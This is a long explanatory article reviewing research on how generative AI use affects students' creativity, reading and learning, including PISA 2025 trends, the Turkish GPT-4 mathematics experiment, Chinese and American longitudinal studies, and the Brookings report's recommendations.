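Planning for variety works better. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026), researchers had AI take on ten personas and write 300 story plots. People who saw some of these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people who saw none. A teacher could do something similar for a class, but a student who asks ChatGPT for an outline the night before an essay is due probably won't.

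### What happens when people write with AI

The Brookings chart on essays is based on a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev, which compared people's writing with a machine's. Nobody in the study wrote with AI, so it can't show what happens to a student who does. *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*, by a high school teacher, nonetheless summarises the chart as "AI use diminishes creativity".

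Other studies of people writing with AI mostly find that the results are more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative and enjoyable, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories resembled each other more. Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes an experiment in which people invented toys using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT, 94% overlapped with others.

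*Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, combines 19 such studies and finds the same effect overall. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. Outside the laboratory, it was small but still present.

AI's effect on writing seems to depend on how much of the work people hand over. In a randomised trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy users of AI wrote essays that resembled one another, and they felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. People who only asked the AI for advice, or used it like a search engine, wrote essays closer to those of people without AI. However, people seem to have chosen how heavily to use it, and those with fewer ideas may have used it more.

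*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people who edited AI-assisted short stories varied the wording, but the structure and style stayed more uniform. A student who changes some of the words in a ChatGPT essay, as Owen did with his third essay on *Macbeth*, may make it look like his own but still have the same argument as his classmates.

The same pattern may be showing up in real applications to American colleges. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The study is unusually relevant to the Brookings report because most applicants are still at school. DT Next's *What 370,000 college essays tell us about AI's effects on creativity* says that the later essays used more varied and colourful language but lacked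 truly creative ideas. However, the researchers couldn't see who had used AI, and other things changed over the same period. For example, the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023, which may have changed what applicants wrote about.

*Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version of the research, included a controlled experiment that avoids this problem. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, students uploaded essays they had written before 2022 and had AI revise them or write new ones. Both kinds of AI essay had more varied words and less varied ideas than the originals, but the revised essays kept more of what made the originals distinct.

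This is fairly good evidence that AI makes students' writing more alike while they use it, but much weaker evidence that it harms their thinking, because similarity is a property of a group of essays, not of any one student. If thirty students get the same idea from ChatGPT, and it is better than what each would have thought of alone, the class has lost variety, but no student has necessarily become less able to think of something original. De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that their findings "do not show that using AI reduces creativity".

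To find out whether students have lost something by using AI, researchers have to test them without it. Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with 1,100 people, using short creative exercises rather than essays. Some people got direct answers from a language model, some got coaching from one, and some worked alone. Later they all did the same kinds of task without help. When asked for unusual uses for a common object, those who had used AI were no more original than the others, and in some cases they were less original and their ideas were more alike.

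De Rooij and Biskjaer also found what they call preliminary evidence, in a small subset of their 19 studies, that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. They compare the overall effect to fixation, in which people who have seen an example find it hard to think beyond it. If fixation explains the lasting effect, people may only be remembering the AI's suggestions, and the effect could fade. In the MIT study, former ChatGPT users also seemed to return to a narrow set of ideas, but there were only nine of them.

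### Cognitive patience

Fortune reports that the Brookings researchers define "cognitive patience" as the ability to sustain attention on complex ideas, and worry that AI summaries of long texts are weakening it. One expert told them that teenagers used to say they didn't like to read, and now say, "I can't read, it's too long." This is an adult's account, and a teenager who says "I can't" may mean "I don't want to".

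People worried about students' reading before chatbots existed. In 2018 Maryanne Wolf, who studies how the brain reads, wrote about students' "cognitive impatience" with long and difficult books, and argued that people who skim on screens all day get less practice at reading deeply. Students have also used study guides for decades to avoid reading works like *Macbeth*. But those guides cover only well-known books, whereas a chatbot can summarise anything a teacher assigns, including short articles.

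According to AVID Open Access's summary of the report, students who have AI simplify or summarise a long document offload the hard part of reading it and become less able to think about complex material. The first claim is plainly true if students read the summary instead of the text. The second needs a test in which some students read summaries for several months, others read the full texts, and then everyone reads something long without help.

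In the OECD's 2025 PISA tests, students reported how often they used chatbots for schoolwork. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, writes that those who used AI to summarise texts, research a new topic or draft assignments scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't, a gap of roughly a year of schooling. He warns that the gap may arise because struggling students rely on AI more. This is especially likely with summaries, since weak readers have the most reason to want them. The gap is also in science scores, so it is only indirect evidence about reading.

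The gap also varied by country. Students who used AI at least weekly to draft assignments scored 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand. Across the OECD, students who used chatbots once or twice a week "to help them learn" scored about the same as those who never used them for this. If chatbots weakened everyone who used them, this group should have done worse too.

### Reading scores before and after ChatGPT

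In the 2025 PISA round, the first since ChatGPT came out, the average reading score across OECD countries fell 14 points from 2022. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, called this the biggest drop ever between two rounds in his speech at the *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026).

The details look a lot like a loss of cognitive patience. Schleicher writes that many students struggled with longer texts that required sustained attention, and that "hasty reading", in which students answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. But students also reported making less effort on the test than students in earlier rounds did, so some of the hasty readers may have been able to read the text but not bothered to.

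The decline also started long before ChatGPT. Reading scores peaked around 2012, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, and have since fallen from 501 to 466, according to Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026). The OECD (2026) reports a 28-point drop between 2015 and 2025. Comparing this with the figures for shorter periods suggests that scores fell about 3 points by 2018, another 11 by 2022 and another 14 by 2025, so roughly half of that drop came before students had ChatGPT.

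Countries differ widely. The ten-year figures below come from trend lines fitted to several rounds, so they don't exactly equal the difference between the first and last scores.

| | Reading trend, 2015–2025 | Change, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland | −64 | −14 |
| Netherlands | −62 | −18 |
| Finland | −55 | −16 |
| Latvia | −51 | −45 |
| France | −44 | −18 |
| OECD average | −27 | −14 |
| United States | −7 | −14 |
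| United Kingdom | −7 | 0 |

The OECD advises caution with the Dutch and American results because of sampling problems. Most of the decline in Iceland, the Netherlands and Finland came before ChatGPT's release, while most of it in Latvia and the United States came afterwards. Scotland's average fell from 526 in 2000 to 488 in 2025, but the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* reports no significant change since 2022.

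The timing of the American decline fits the Brookings account best, but younger American children were getting worse at reading too. The Pulse of NH's *US students' reading scores take a dive, new data shows* (2026) notes that fourth and eighth graders' scores also fell in 2024, and fourth graders, who are nine or ten, presumably use chatbots much less for homework. Schleicher compared PISA with PIRLS, a reading test taken mainly by nine- and ten-year-olds, and found that most of the falls in PISA reading had shown up earlier in PIRLS, whose 2016 and 2021 rounds both predated ChatGPT. He suggests several possible causes, including social media, less reading for pleasure and more absence from school, and says the data can't show which of them matter.

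If AI were the main cause of the recent drop, reading scores would probably have fallen most where students use it most. Schleicher names nine places that have earlier scores for comparison and where more than 40% of students use AI to draft assignments at least weekly. Reading scores rose in five of them (Thailand, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates). In the other four (Macao, Singapore, Mongolia and the Ukrainian regions that took part), they fell by between 4 and 9 points, less than the OECD average. Scores fell by 13 points in Japan and 12 in Estonia, where students make more limited use of AI for schoolwork. These comparisons are crude because the places differ in many other ways, and using AI to draft an essay isn't the same as using it to skip reading a text. AI could still be making reading worse in all of these places, with better schooling hiding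 the damage in some, but it is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

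## Experiments that tested students after the AI was taken away

Researchers can avoid most of the problems with surveys and test trends by running an experiment. They randomly choose which students practise with AI, then take it away and give everyone the same test.

The final test is necessary because performance (how well a student does with help) can differ from learning (what the student can later do without it). Owen's A− for an essay that ChatGPT wrote measures only his performance.

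Random assignment keeps students' own choices from determining who uses AI. In the earlier example of 200 students, heavy users scored lower only because weaker students had chosen to use AI more. If a coin toss had decided which students used AI, each group would have had about 50 stronger and 50 weaker students, and an average score close to 60. A large gap between the groups on a later test would then almost certainly be due to AI.

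### The Turkish mathematics experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, where nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the journal PNAS published in 2025. The experiment is a good test of the Brookings claim because the students were teenagers doing ordinary schoolwork that counted towards their grades.

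The researchers held four 90-minute sessions with each of about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher first went over a topic the class had already studied. The students then worked through practice problems and finally took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

Only the practice period differed between the groups. One group had its textbook and notes. Another had a plain chatbot, much like ChatGPT, and a third had a chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers. The researchers assigned whole classes to a group, but the school had already put students into those classes at random. (The main results leave out the honours classes, which it had not filled that way.)

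One practice problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot usually gave the full solution to a student who asked for the answer. The other chatbot had instructions never to give the full solution. It asked what the student had tried, and it might then ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. Teachers had given it the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

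The table gives average scores out of 100. Each AI group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's chatbot.

| | Students | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 320 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 242 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot with teachers' hints | 277 | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the group without AI during practice but 17% worse on the exam, so practice scores alone would have made the chatbot look helpful. Students whose chatbot gave hints scored more than twice as high as the group without AI in practice but no differently on the exam, so the hints prevented the harm without teaching students anything extra. Distraction from laptops can't explain the plain chatbot's bad result, because the students who got hints had laptops too.

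The 17% is a rough estimate, based on a gap of 5.4 points with a margin of error from about 1 point to 10. In the simpler comparison the researchers had committed to in advance, the gap was 3.5 points, or 11%. But students with the plain chatbot scored significantly lower in every version of the analysis the researchers report, so there is little doubt that the chatbot did some harm.

The exam came straight after the practice and covered the same kinds of problem. Its results therefore show that students learned less from the practice, not that they lost an ability they already had or became worse at reasoning in general. Such missed practice could add up to what Winthrop calls cognitive stunting, but four sessions are far too few to show whether it does.

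### What students did with the plain chatbot

In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers sorted the first message each student sent about each problem. With the plain chatbot, between 49% and 68% of these, depending on the session, either asked for the answer or just repeated the question. Only 8% to 15% asked for help solving the problem. Students whose chatbot wouldn't give them the solution gradually changed their approach, and by the fourth session they most often began by offering their own answer for it to check.

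Copying wasn't even a good way to do the practice problems. Bastani and colleagues gave the plain chatbot each of the 57 problems ten times, and it got the answer right only 51% of the time. They found no clear sign that it harmed students by teaching them wrong methods. If it had, students should have done especially badly on exam problems where the chatbot had reasoned wrongly about the matching practice problem. They also found that the chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. High school students should be able to catch arithmetic errors, so most were probably copying the answers without following the working.

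Chatbots have become far better at school mathematics since 2023, so it matters how much of the harm came from the chatbot's errors. The researchers' estimates imply that if the chatbot had always been right, students would still have scored 3.5 points lower on the exam, which is about two-thirds of the full gap. That figure is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. But a chatbot that is nearly always right gives students even less reason to work through a problem themselves.

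Students who had used the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. In a survey after each exam, they rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as the group without AI did. Those who had received hints rated their exam performance higher than the group without AI did, though they hadn't done better. Both AI groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI's help than the group without AI was, by roughly two and four minutes.

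These students couldn't judge a lesson that had just ended, which is another reason not to rely on the Brookings interviews for how AI affects thinking over several years. The interviews could understate the harm as easily as exaggerate it.

### How many experiments there are

The Turkish study was one of very few such experiments when the Brookings report came out. In the Stanford review mentioned earlier, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found strong causal evidence in only 20 of 818 papers. Fourteen of the 20 were about tools for students. Seven of those studies took place at universities and seven at high schools, and none at a school in the United States.

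The count has since more than doubled. In an update from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues list 52 papers with strong causal evidence, 42 of them about tools for students. Five of the new papers involve American schoolchildren, though only two of those are randomized trials. Most of the other new studies took place at universities.

"Strong" refers to the design of these 52 studies rather than their size. They include the MIT essay study and an experiment with only 20 programming students. They also measure quite different things, from unaided exam marks to how much students enjoyed the lesson, so counting the results for and against AI wouldn't be very informative.

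Education Week (2026) headlined its article on the research "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple". Walker and colleagues at Stanford are similarly cautious. They conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce their work, but that neither kind of use has consistent effects.

### Gains, losses and no effect

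Four recent experiments from the Stanford update show the range. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran a very large experiment in American middle schools. Google and its partner Fab AI (2026) tested an AI study tool in Sierra Leone. Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested students again up to a week later, and Barcaui (2025) waited 45 days.

| | Students | Age | AI tool | Duration or delay | Result |
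|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | 6,997 in the US | Grades 6–8 | Tutor giving hints and explanations in a maths program | Delayed test | No significant overall gain |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,423 in Sierra Leone | Grades 7–8 | Gemini Guided Learning, in half of maths lessons | 8 weeks | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| Heldreth and colleagues | 58 in the US | High school | Textbook that adapts to the student, with quizzes and feedback | Tests at once and after 3–7 days | Higher scores than with an ordinary digital textbook, both times |
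| Barcaui | 85 in Brazil | University | ChatGPT, without guidance | Surprise test after 45 days | Lower scores than without AI |

Barcaui's result looks most like the harm the Brookings report describes, because it showed up a month and a half later. But the students who prepared their presentations with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on them, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. They may have learned less mainly because they worked for 45% less time, so the result doesn't show that an hour spent with ChatGPT teaches less than an hour without it. Learning less for this reason is still a drawback of using AI, since most students will take the time saving if they can.

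The gain in Sierra Leone was respectable. An improvement of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of it. However, Google was testing its own product. The lessons with AI also included pair work and class discussion, and they were compared with standard teaching, so some of the gain may have come from better-planned lessons. Students who were already stronger in maths gained more.

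The textbook experiment had only 58 students, and it has a similar weakness. The ordinary textbook had no quizzes or feedback, which help people remember things whether or not AI produces them.

The study by Oreopoulos and colleagues deserves the most weight of the four because of its size. Their AI tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions, and it didn't improve their overall scores on a later test. It helped with one practised item, but only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. As in Turkey, a tutor that gave hints did little to help students once they no longer had it.

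Three of these four tools were made for teaching, so they are closer to what the Brookings report calls narrow use. The results of experiments with general chatbots conflict more sharply. Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, and those who used AI knew more about it than those who used traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. Students who mainly had AI draft their essays produced better essays at the time, but lost that advantage when they later wrote one alone. Those students had chosen how to use the AI, so they may already have differed from the others.

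The results likely differed from those in Turkey partly because the students needed different things. The undergraduates knew little about their topic, and a chatbot is a convenient source of explanations. The Turkish students had already studied their topic and had just heard their teacher review it, so they needed practice in solving problems, which the plain chatbot let them skip.

In a third experiment, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 students in England, aged 14 and 15, study two passages by taking notes, asking a chatbot about them, or doing both. Students who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, yet students preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it helped them more. The experiment shows that taking notes works better than questioning a chatbot, but not whether questioning a chatbot is worse than only reading the passages, because no group did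 that.

Students can also be worse off when teachers save time by handing work to AI. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (2026) gave some of 193 Turkish teachers an AI assistant for a semester. The teachers mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Exam scores didn't change on average, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers. The experiment doesn't establish why the AI assistant had these effects.

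### Months and years of ordinary use

Experiments with a set tool and a set lesson can't show what happens when teenagers use whatever chatbot they like, at home, for years. Two large studies come closer to showing this, but neither assigned AI at random.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses up to 30 months of marks from 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In June 2025, students reported when they had first used generative AI, after teachers had told them to check the registration dates in their apps. The researchers compared the change in students' marks after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never started. If users fell from 100 to 85 while non-users rose from 100 to 102, for example, the estimated effect would be −17. This comparison removes the effect of any fixed difference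 between the groups, such as users always having had lower marks.

After six months of AI use, students' homework scores were 18% higher, and their average time on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores were also 24% lower in high school entrance exams and 18% lower in college entrance exams, though the full loss took about two years to appear. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short experiments underestimate the damage.

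The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had only small losses, and they hadn't been better students beforehand.

If these results are right, they are the best evidence so far for the Brookings feedback loop, at least for school subjects. But the effect is suspiciously large. A 20% drop in the monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the year group to the bottom 8%. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the drop is about half as large when measured against the spread in a single subject. Even then, the Chinese effect is more than three times the drop of about 0.2 standard deviations among the Turkish students with the plain chatbot.

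Something else may have changed when students started using AI. Most used it through apps, and a fourteen-year-old who gets a new phone might install a chatbot and several games in the same week. Her exam marks could then fall mainly because of the games. A student who has stopped caring about school might also turn to AI at that point. In either case, the comparison would count the whole drop as an effect of AI. The remaining non-users were also an unusual group by June 2025, since about 80% of students in the county had used AI by then.

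The higher homework marks and shorter working times do suggest that many students were having AI do their homework, so AI probably explains part of the loss. The estimated loss from five months of use has shrunk from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. It also shrank among a fixed group of early users, so a change in the sort of student using AI probably doesn't fully explain the drop. The researchers think students or teachers may be adapting.

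The other study, by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), accounts for new phones and fading interest by comparing two kinds of math problems. It covers 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an American mathematics program, by students from fifth grade to college. Some of the program's problems are text that a student can easily paste into a chatbot, while others depend on graphs, which were harder to enter. A student who stops trying should get worse at both kinds. After ChatGPT came out, the time older students spent on text problems without supervision fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems. When they were later supervised, their odds of getting text problems right had fallen by about 25% relative to graph problems.

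A 25% fall in the odds would lower a score of 70% on the text problems to only about 64%. This seems a more believable estimate of the harm than the Chinese one, though it averages over all students, including those who never used a chatbot. Something other than AI, such as the general decline in reading, could have affected text problems in particular, but it is harder to see why that would make students finish them faster.

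### What nobody has tested

All of this evidence falls well short of establishing the Brookings claim about children's thinking, because researchers have mostly tested whether students learned particular schoolwork. The Turkish exams covered topics such as combinatorics, and a student who learns less combinatorics may reason just as well as before about history or about whom to trust.

Kao and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing thinking itself. Ninety Taiwanese tenth graders did science activities with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks students questions to guide their reasoning, or with feedback from classmates, or with neither. Those who used Study Mode scored highest on argumentation and critical thinking. This is the opposite of what the Brookings report warns of, but Study Mode prompted students to do what the researchers then measured. The result is little evidence of what happens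 to a student who uses an ordinary chatbot to avoid arguing at all.

No one has run an experiment over several years. One of the longest with schoolchildren lasted five months, in a programming course for 770 Taiwanese high school students. All the students had the same AI tutor, and the groups differed only in how the software chose their next practice problem, so the study can't show whether they would have been better off without AI. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb write in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* that long-term effects on achievement and broader abilities such as critical thinking remain largely unexplored. They also note that the gains from other educational programmes often fade, and losses might too.

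A long experiment would be difficult to run because researchers would have to keep one group of students away from chatbots at home as well as at school, and most teenagers already use them. Researchers could more easily assign some schools to have students do all their important work in class without AI, then compare reasoning scores several years later. This would test a school policy, though, and the students might still use AI for everything else.

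Almost no studies cover young children. The youngest students in the Stanford reviews' studies of student tools were the fifth graders who used ALEKS, and in that study working time changed among older students. Two studies of American sixth graders found better scores on state English tests in classes that used an AI reading and writing program, but neither assigned students at random. The Brookings report also covers seven-year-olds, who are still learning to read and subtract. They have more to lose than a sixteen-year-old if a chatbot does their work, but they also do more of that work in front of a teacher, so we can't simply infer from the results for teenagers whether younger children would be harmed more or less.

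## Uses of AI that support thinking, and what the report recommends

In the experiments, students tended to learn less when AI did the work for them, and some learned more when it explained things or quizzed them. This broadly fits the claim in the Brookings report that narrow use of AI can strengthen learning when the content is checked and the teaching around it is sound.

### Narrow use in practice

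Winthrop's usual example is the interactive textbook that explains a paragraph again when a child can't follow it. The child still has to understand the paragraph, and the software only replaces an explanation that didn't work. The adaptive textbook that did well in the small American experiment was a similar tool, though its quizzes may explain its good result.

Burns and colleagues also list help with reading, especially for second-language learners, and with the writing process. A girl who moved to Germany at twelve may know why the First World War began, but put so much effort into German word order that she writes down little of what she knows. If software corrects her word order, she can concentrate on the history. But in a German lesson, the same correction would do the exercise for her.

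The third example comes from a teacher with many neurodivergent students, such as those with autism or ADHD. These students struggle with "timing, pacing, and particularly structure". Once someone has shown them which prompts to use, they get AI to help them plan their work, and they like being able to ask as many questions as they want.

Planning was also the first thing that Owen, the fourteen-year-old with six essays to write, handed to ChatGPT. Whether the help is good for a student depends on what the student would do without it. Owen could plan an essay, slowly and not very well, so he lost practice. A student who would otherwise stare at a blank page for an hour loses very little, and may pick up the habit of planning if the teacher gradually withdraws the help. The teacher doesn't mention special software or vetted content, so the use is narrow mainly because an adult taught the students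 what to ask for.

### The review of 84 studies

In her May 2026 commentary for Brookings, Winthrop cites "a review of 84 empirical studies" to support the case for narrow use. She very probably means *A Systematic Review of Generative AI in K–12* (2025), which also covers 84 studies. The researchers, at Hunan University in China, searched two academic databases for studies in which learners aged 3 to 18 used generative AI. They excluded opinion surveys and research on university students.

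Twenty-six of the studies were about language and literacy. In some, AI supplied visual aids for poetry and classical literature. In others, it gave children texts at their own reading level, or commented on their writing when teachers had little time to do so. A few studies concerned students with dysgraphia (a difficulty with writing) or students from rural areas and language minorities.

The benefits reported in the 84 studies include deeper knowledge, better skills and more engagement. The risks include false information, less original work, over-reliance and loss of motivation. Winthrop concludes from the review that AI "can be integrated as a support to student learning", an accurate but modest claim. The reviewers accepted qualitative studies as well as experiments, so the 84 papers are better evidence of what teachers and families have tried than of what works. The Stanford team,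 which accepted only strong causal evidence, found 20 papers from roughly the same period.

The review also can't show that narrow use is better than wide use. The Hunan researchers included only studies of real teaching or learning activities, so their review would offer little evidence about teenagers who paste homework into ChatGPT on their own.

Another review, *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance*, combines 19 studies of school and college students and finds an average gain of 0.683 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about three-quarters of it. That gain is far larger than the one in Sierra Leone, and its size may partly reflect how the studies measured performance.

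Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, warn about reviews like this one. Jason Lodge is an educational psychologist at the University of Queensland, and Leslie Loble is a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, which published their report. They argue that studies with positive results often measure how students perform with AI or soon after using it, not what they retain. The warning is fair, but they apply it unevenly. They treat the Turkish mathematics experiment as proof of harm to "long-term, durable learning", although its exams came straight after the practice sessions.

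### Offloading and outsourcing

Lodge and Loble's most useful contribution is a way to tell good offloading from bad. They start from cognitive load theory, according to which people can keep only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, perhaps four. Long-term memory has practically no limit, and learning means building organised knowledge there. They use "intrinsic load" for the effort that the material itself requires, and "extraneous load" for the effort added by things like confusing instructions or a badly laid out worksheet.

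Handing extraneous load to AI can help a student, as with Owen's bibliography. A student who hands over intrinsic load, which Lodge and Loble call outsourcing, skips the learning.

Suppose Owen's teacher sets a seventh essay, on whether Lady Macbeth is to blame for Duncan's murder. She wants the class to practise arguing from a text. Owen could use ChatGPT in either of these ways:

| Step | Offloading | Outsourcing |
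|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads the scenes and asks what a few old words mean | Asks for a summary |
| Taking a position | Decides that Macbeth is mostly to blame | Asks which answer is easiest to defend |
| Finding evidence | Chooses three speeches | Asks for three quotations |
| Testing the argument | Writes a plan, asks for the best objection to it, and answers the objection | Skips this step |
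| Writing | Writes every paragraph | Asks for 800 words |
| Checking | Asks for a list of spelling mistakes and corrects them | Changes some of the words |

Both essays could get an A−, but only the first would give Owen practice at arguing. It would probably take him several hours. He would also need to plan it before asking ChatGPT for objections, because otherwise his argument would come from ChatGPT.

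Whether a request supports thinking or outsources it depends on the purpose of the lesson. If the teacher had set the essay to practise spelling, asking AI for a list of mistakes would be outsourcing.

Lodge and Loble include coming up with ideas in the work that a student misses by having AI write an essay, but they also count brainstorming with AI as beneficial. Their main evidence is a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues with 240 participants. The researchers taught some students to leave brainstorming and grammar to AI and to do the analysis and evaluation themselves, and these students' critical thinking improved more than that of the comparison groups. But this was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The lessons also directed students towards analysis, which might have helped them without any AI. For Owen, who couldn't get past the first sentence of his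 fifth essay, coming up with ideas is probably what he most needs to practise.

A student's goal in using AI also matters. Lodge and Loble cite an analysis of 1,445 writing sessions in which students' work improved when they reworked the AI's text and got worse when they accepted it unchanged. Better writers are probably more inclined to rework a text, so reworking may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a student who only wants to finish has no reason to choose the slower way of using AI, even after a teacher has explained the difference.

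### Why students who know less are more exposed

Owen is also more likely to outsource his essay than a classmate who knows *Macbeth* well, because he has to keep the plot, the old-fashioned language and the structure of an essay in mind all at once. His classmate remembers the plot without effort, so she can give her whole attention to the argument.

A beginner is also less able to check the answer. Lodge and Loble cite the psychologist Daniel Willingham, who argues that beginners notice the surface of a problem and miss the principle underneath. A beginner may not see that the same equation solves a question about two trains and a question about two taps filling a bath. If a chatbot uses the wrong equation, the beginner has no way to tell. The answer will be just as fluent as a correct one, and Lodge and Loble warn that students mistake text that is easy to read for something they have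 understood. They expect a "Matthew effect", in which students who already know a lot use AI to learn faster and the others fall further behind.

Walker and colleagues describe two experiments that fit this account. In one, beginner programmers in Canada who had AI write complete solutions did well on the task but understood little of the code. In the other, students learned most from an AI tool if they were good at writing prompts and checking the answers. But Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI widens the gaps between students in general.

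Students can also find AI more useful because they know little about a subject, as was probably true of the American undergraduates who were new to their technical topic. Beginners have the most to gain when a chatbot explains something well, but they also stand to lose the most if it gives them a finished answer.

### The recommendations

The report's twelve recommendations are grouped under the three headings in its subtitle, Prosper, Prepare and Protect. Brookings' *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI* (2026), a brief from March, sets out who should act on each recommendation. Five of the twelve relate most directly to offloading.

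| Recommendation | Who should act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change what students do at school | All eight groups in the brief, from governments to students | Debates in which students switch sides midway |
| Use AI tools that "teach, not tell" | Technology companies | A writing program that has students find three weaknesses in an essay before it comments |
| Research children's learning and development | Researchers and funders | Studies that follow children over time |
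| Build AI literacy | Governments and education systems | Sessions led by students on when not to use AI |
| Support families | Families, civil society organisations and children | A family plan for limiting screen time |

The other seven recommendations are for AI tools designed with teachers, students and parents; training for teachers; a clear vision of ethical use; new ways to pay for access; platforms that put children's mental health ahead of engagement; regulation; and purchasing rules that protect students' privacy and safety.

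Changing schoolwork matters most for reducing offloading, because the authors trace many of the harms to schools that reward students for completing tasks. A speech from ChatGPT is little help to a student who has to defend one side of a debate and then the other. The authors also want teaching that is "AI-aware, AI-assisted, and, when necessary, AI-resistant", which means teachers decide when to do without AI.

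They are less helpful on where to draw that line. The brief lists drafting and coming up with ideas among the tasks AI can support, and reserves discussion, work with classmates and the development of students' own voices for people. But Owen's trouble began when he let ChatGPT do the outline and then the draft. A teacher who followed this list could end up approving the habit that worries the authors.

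They also suggest that students record when AI helps them struggle productively and when it leads them to offload their thinking. This would be easy to do, but the Turkish students who learned less with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, so their records might have been wrong.

The advice on tools that teach has more evidence behind it, though the results are mixed. Lodge and Loble cite three studies in which built-in prompts, or help that gradually faded, improved students' learning or made them think more actively. In a fourth study, prompts to reflect failed because students kept relying on the AI. They think the prompts worked where students couldn't skip them. Lodge and Loble also describe a proposal for software that plays a confused beginner, so the student has to explain.

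One of the Brookings examples wouldn't prevent offloading at all. The report recommends "explainable" AI, such as a tutor that answers 15 + 27 with 42 and then shows that it added 20 and then 7. A student can copy the 42 and ignore the explanation, as students in Turkey seem to have done with the plain chatbot's solutions. Students can't do this with a tutor that gives only hints, like the other Turkish chatbot.

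Lodge and Loble think AI literacy is useful but does not solve the problem of students outsourcing their thinking, and that it could take money away from helping teachers. Lessons on how chatbots work would probably make little difference to Owen the night before an essay is due, since he knows he is taking a shortcut. Lessons on which parts of a task to do alone might help him more, but they are hard to separate from ordinary good teaching.

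The report's boldest suggestion for research is that governments consider testing general chatbots and AI companions as they test drugs, with a series of trials and public labels that list proven harms. This would produce the evidence that is now missing. But a company may replace its chatbot several times during a three-year study, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial.

The brief suggests that families talk about what screen time displaces, agree on limits and set a good example. Much offloading happens at home, so schools can't deal with it alone. Parents may not be able to either. The authors criticise technology companies for leaving so much of children's safety to busy families.

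### Criticism of the recommendations

Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, considers the recommendations the weaker part of the report. According to the National Education Policy Center, he found little guidance on how to choose among them or carry them out, and little clarity about who should do so.

The March brief partly answers the last complaint by giving each group a leading or supporting role. But it gives all eight groups some part in changing schoolwork, which makes it easy for each to leave the work to the others. The brief also doesn't rank the recommendations, so a headteacher with one training day and no extra money still can't tell whether to spend the day on AI literacy or on redesigning homework.

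fitzyhistory, the teacher who reviewed the report, calls the recommendations "thoughtful, and largely abstract" and doubts that schools will act on them. The authors themselves say that the basic structure of schooling has hardly changed since the late nineteenth century, despite many calls for reform. They also say that AI shouldn't drive educational change, and fitzyhistory objects that they name nothing else that could.

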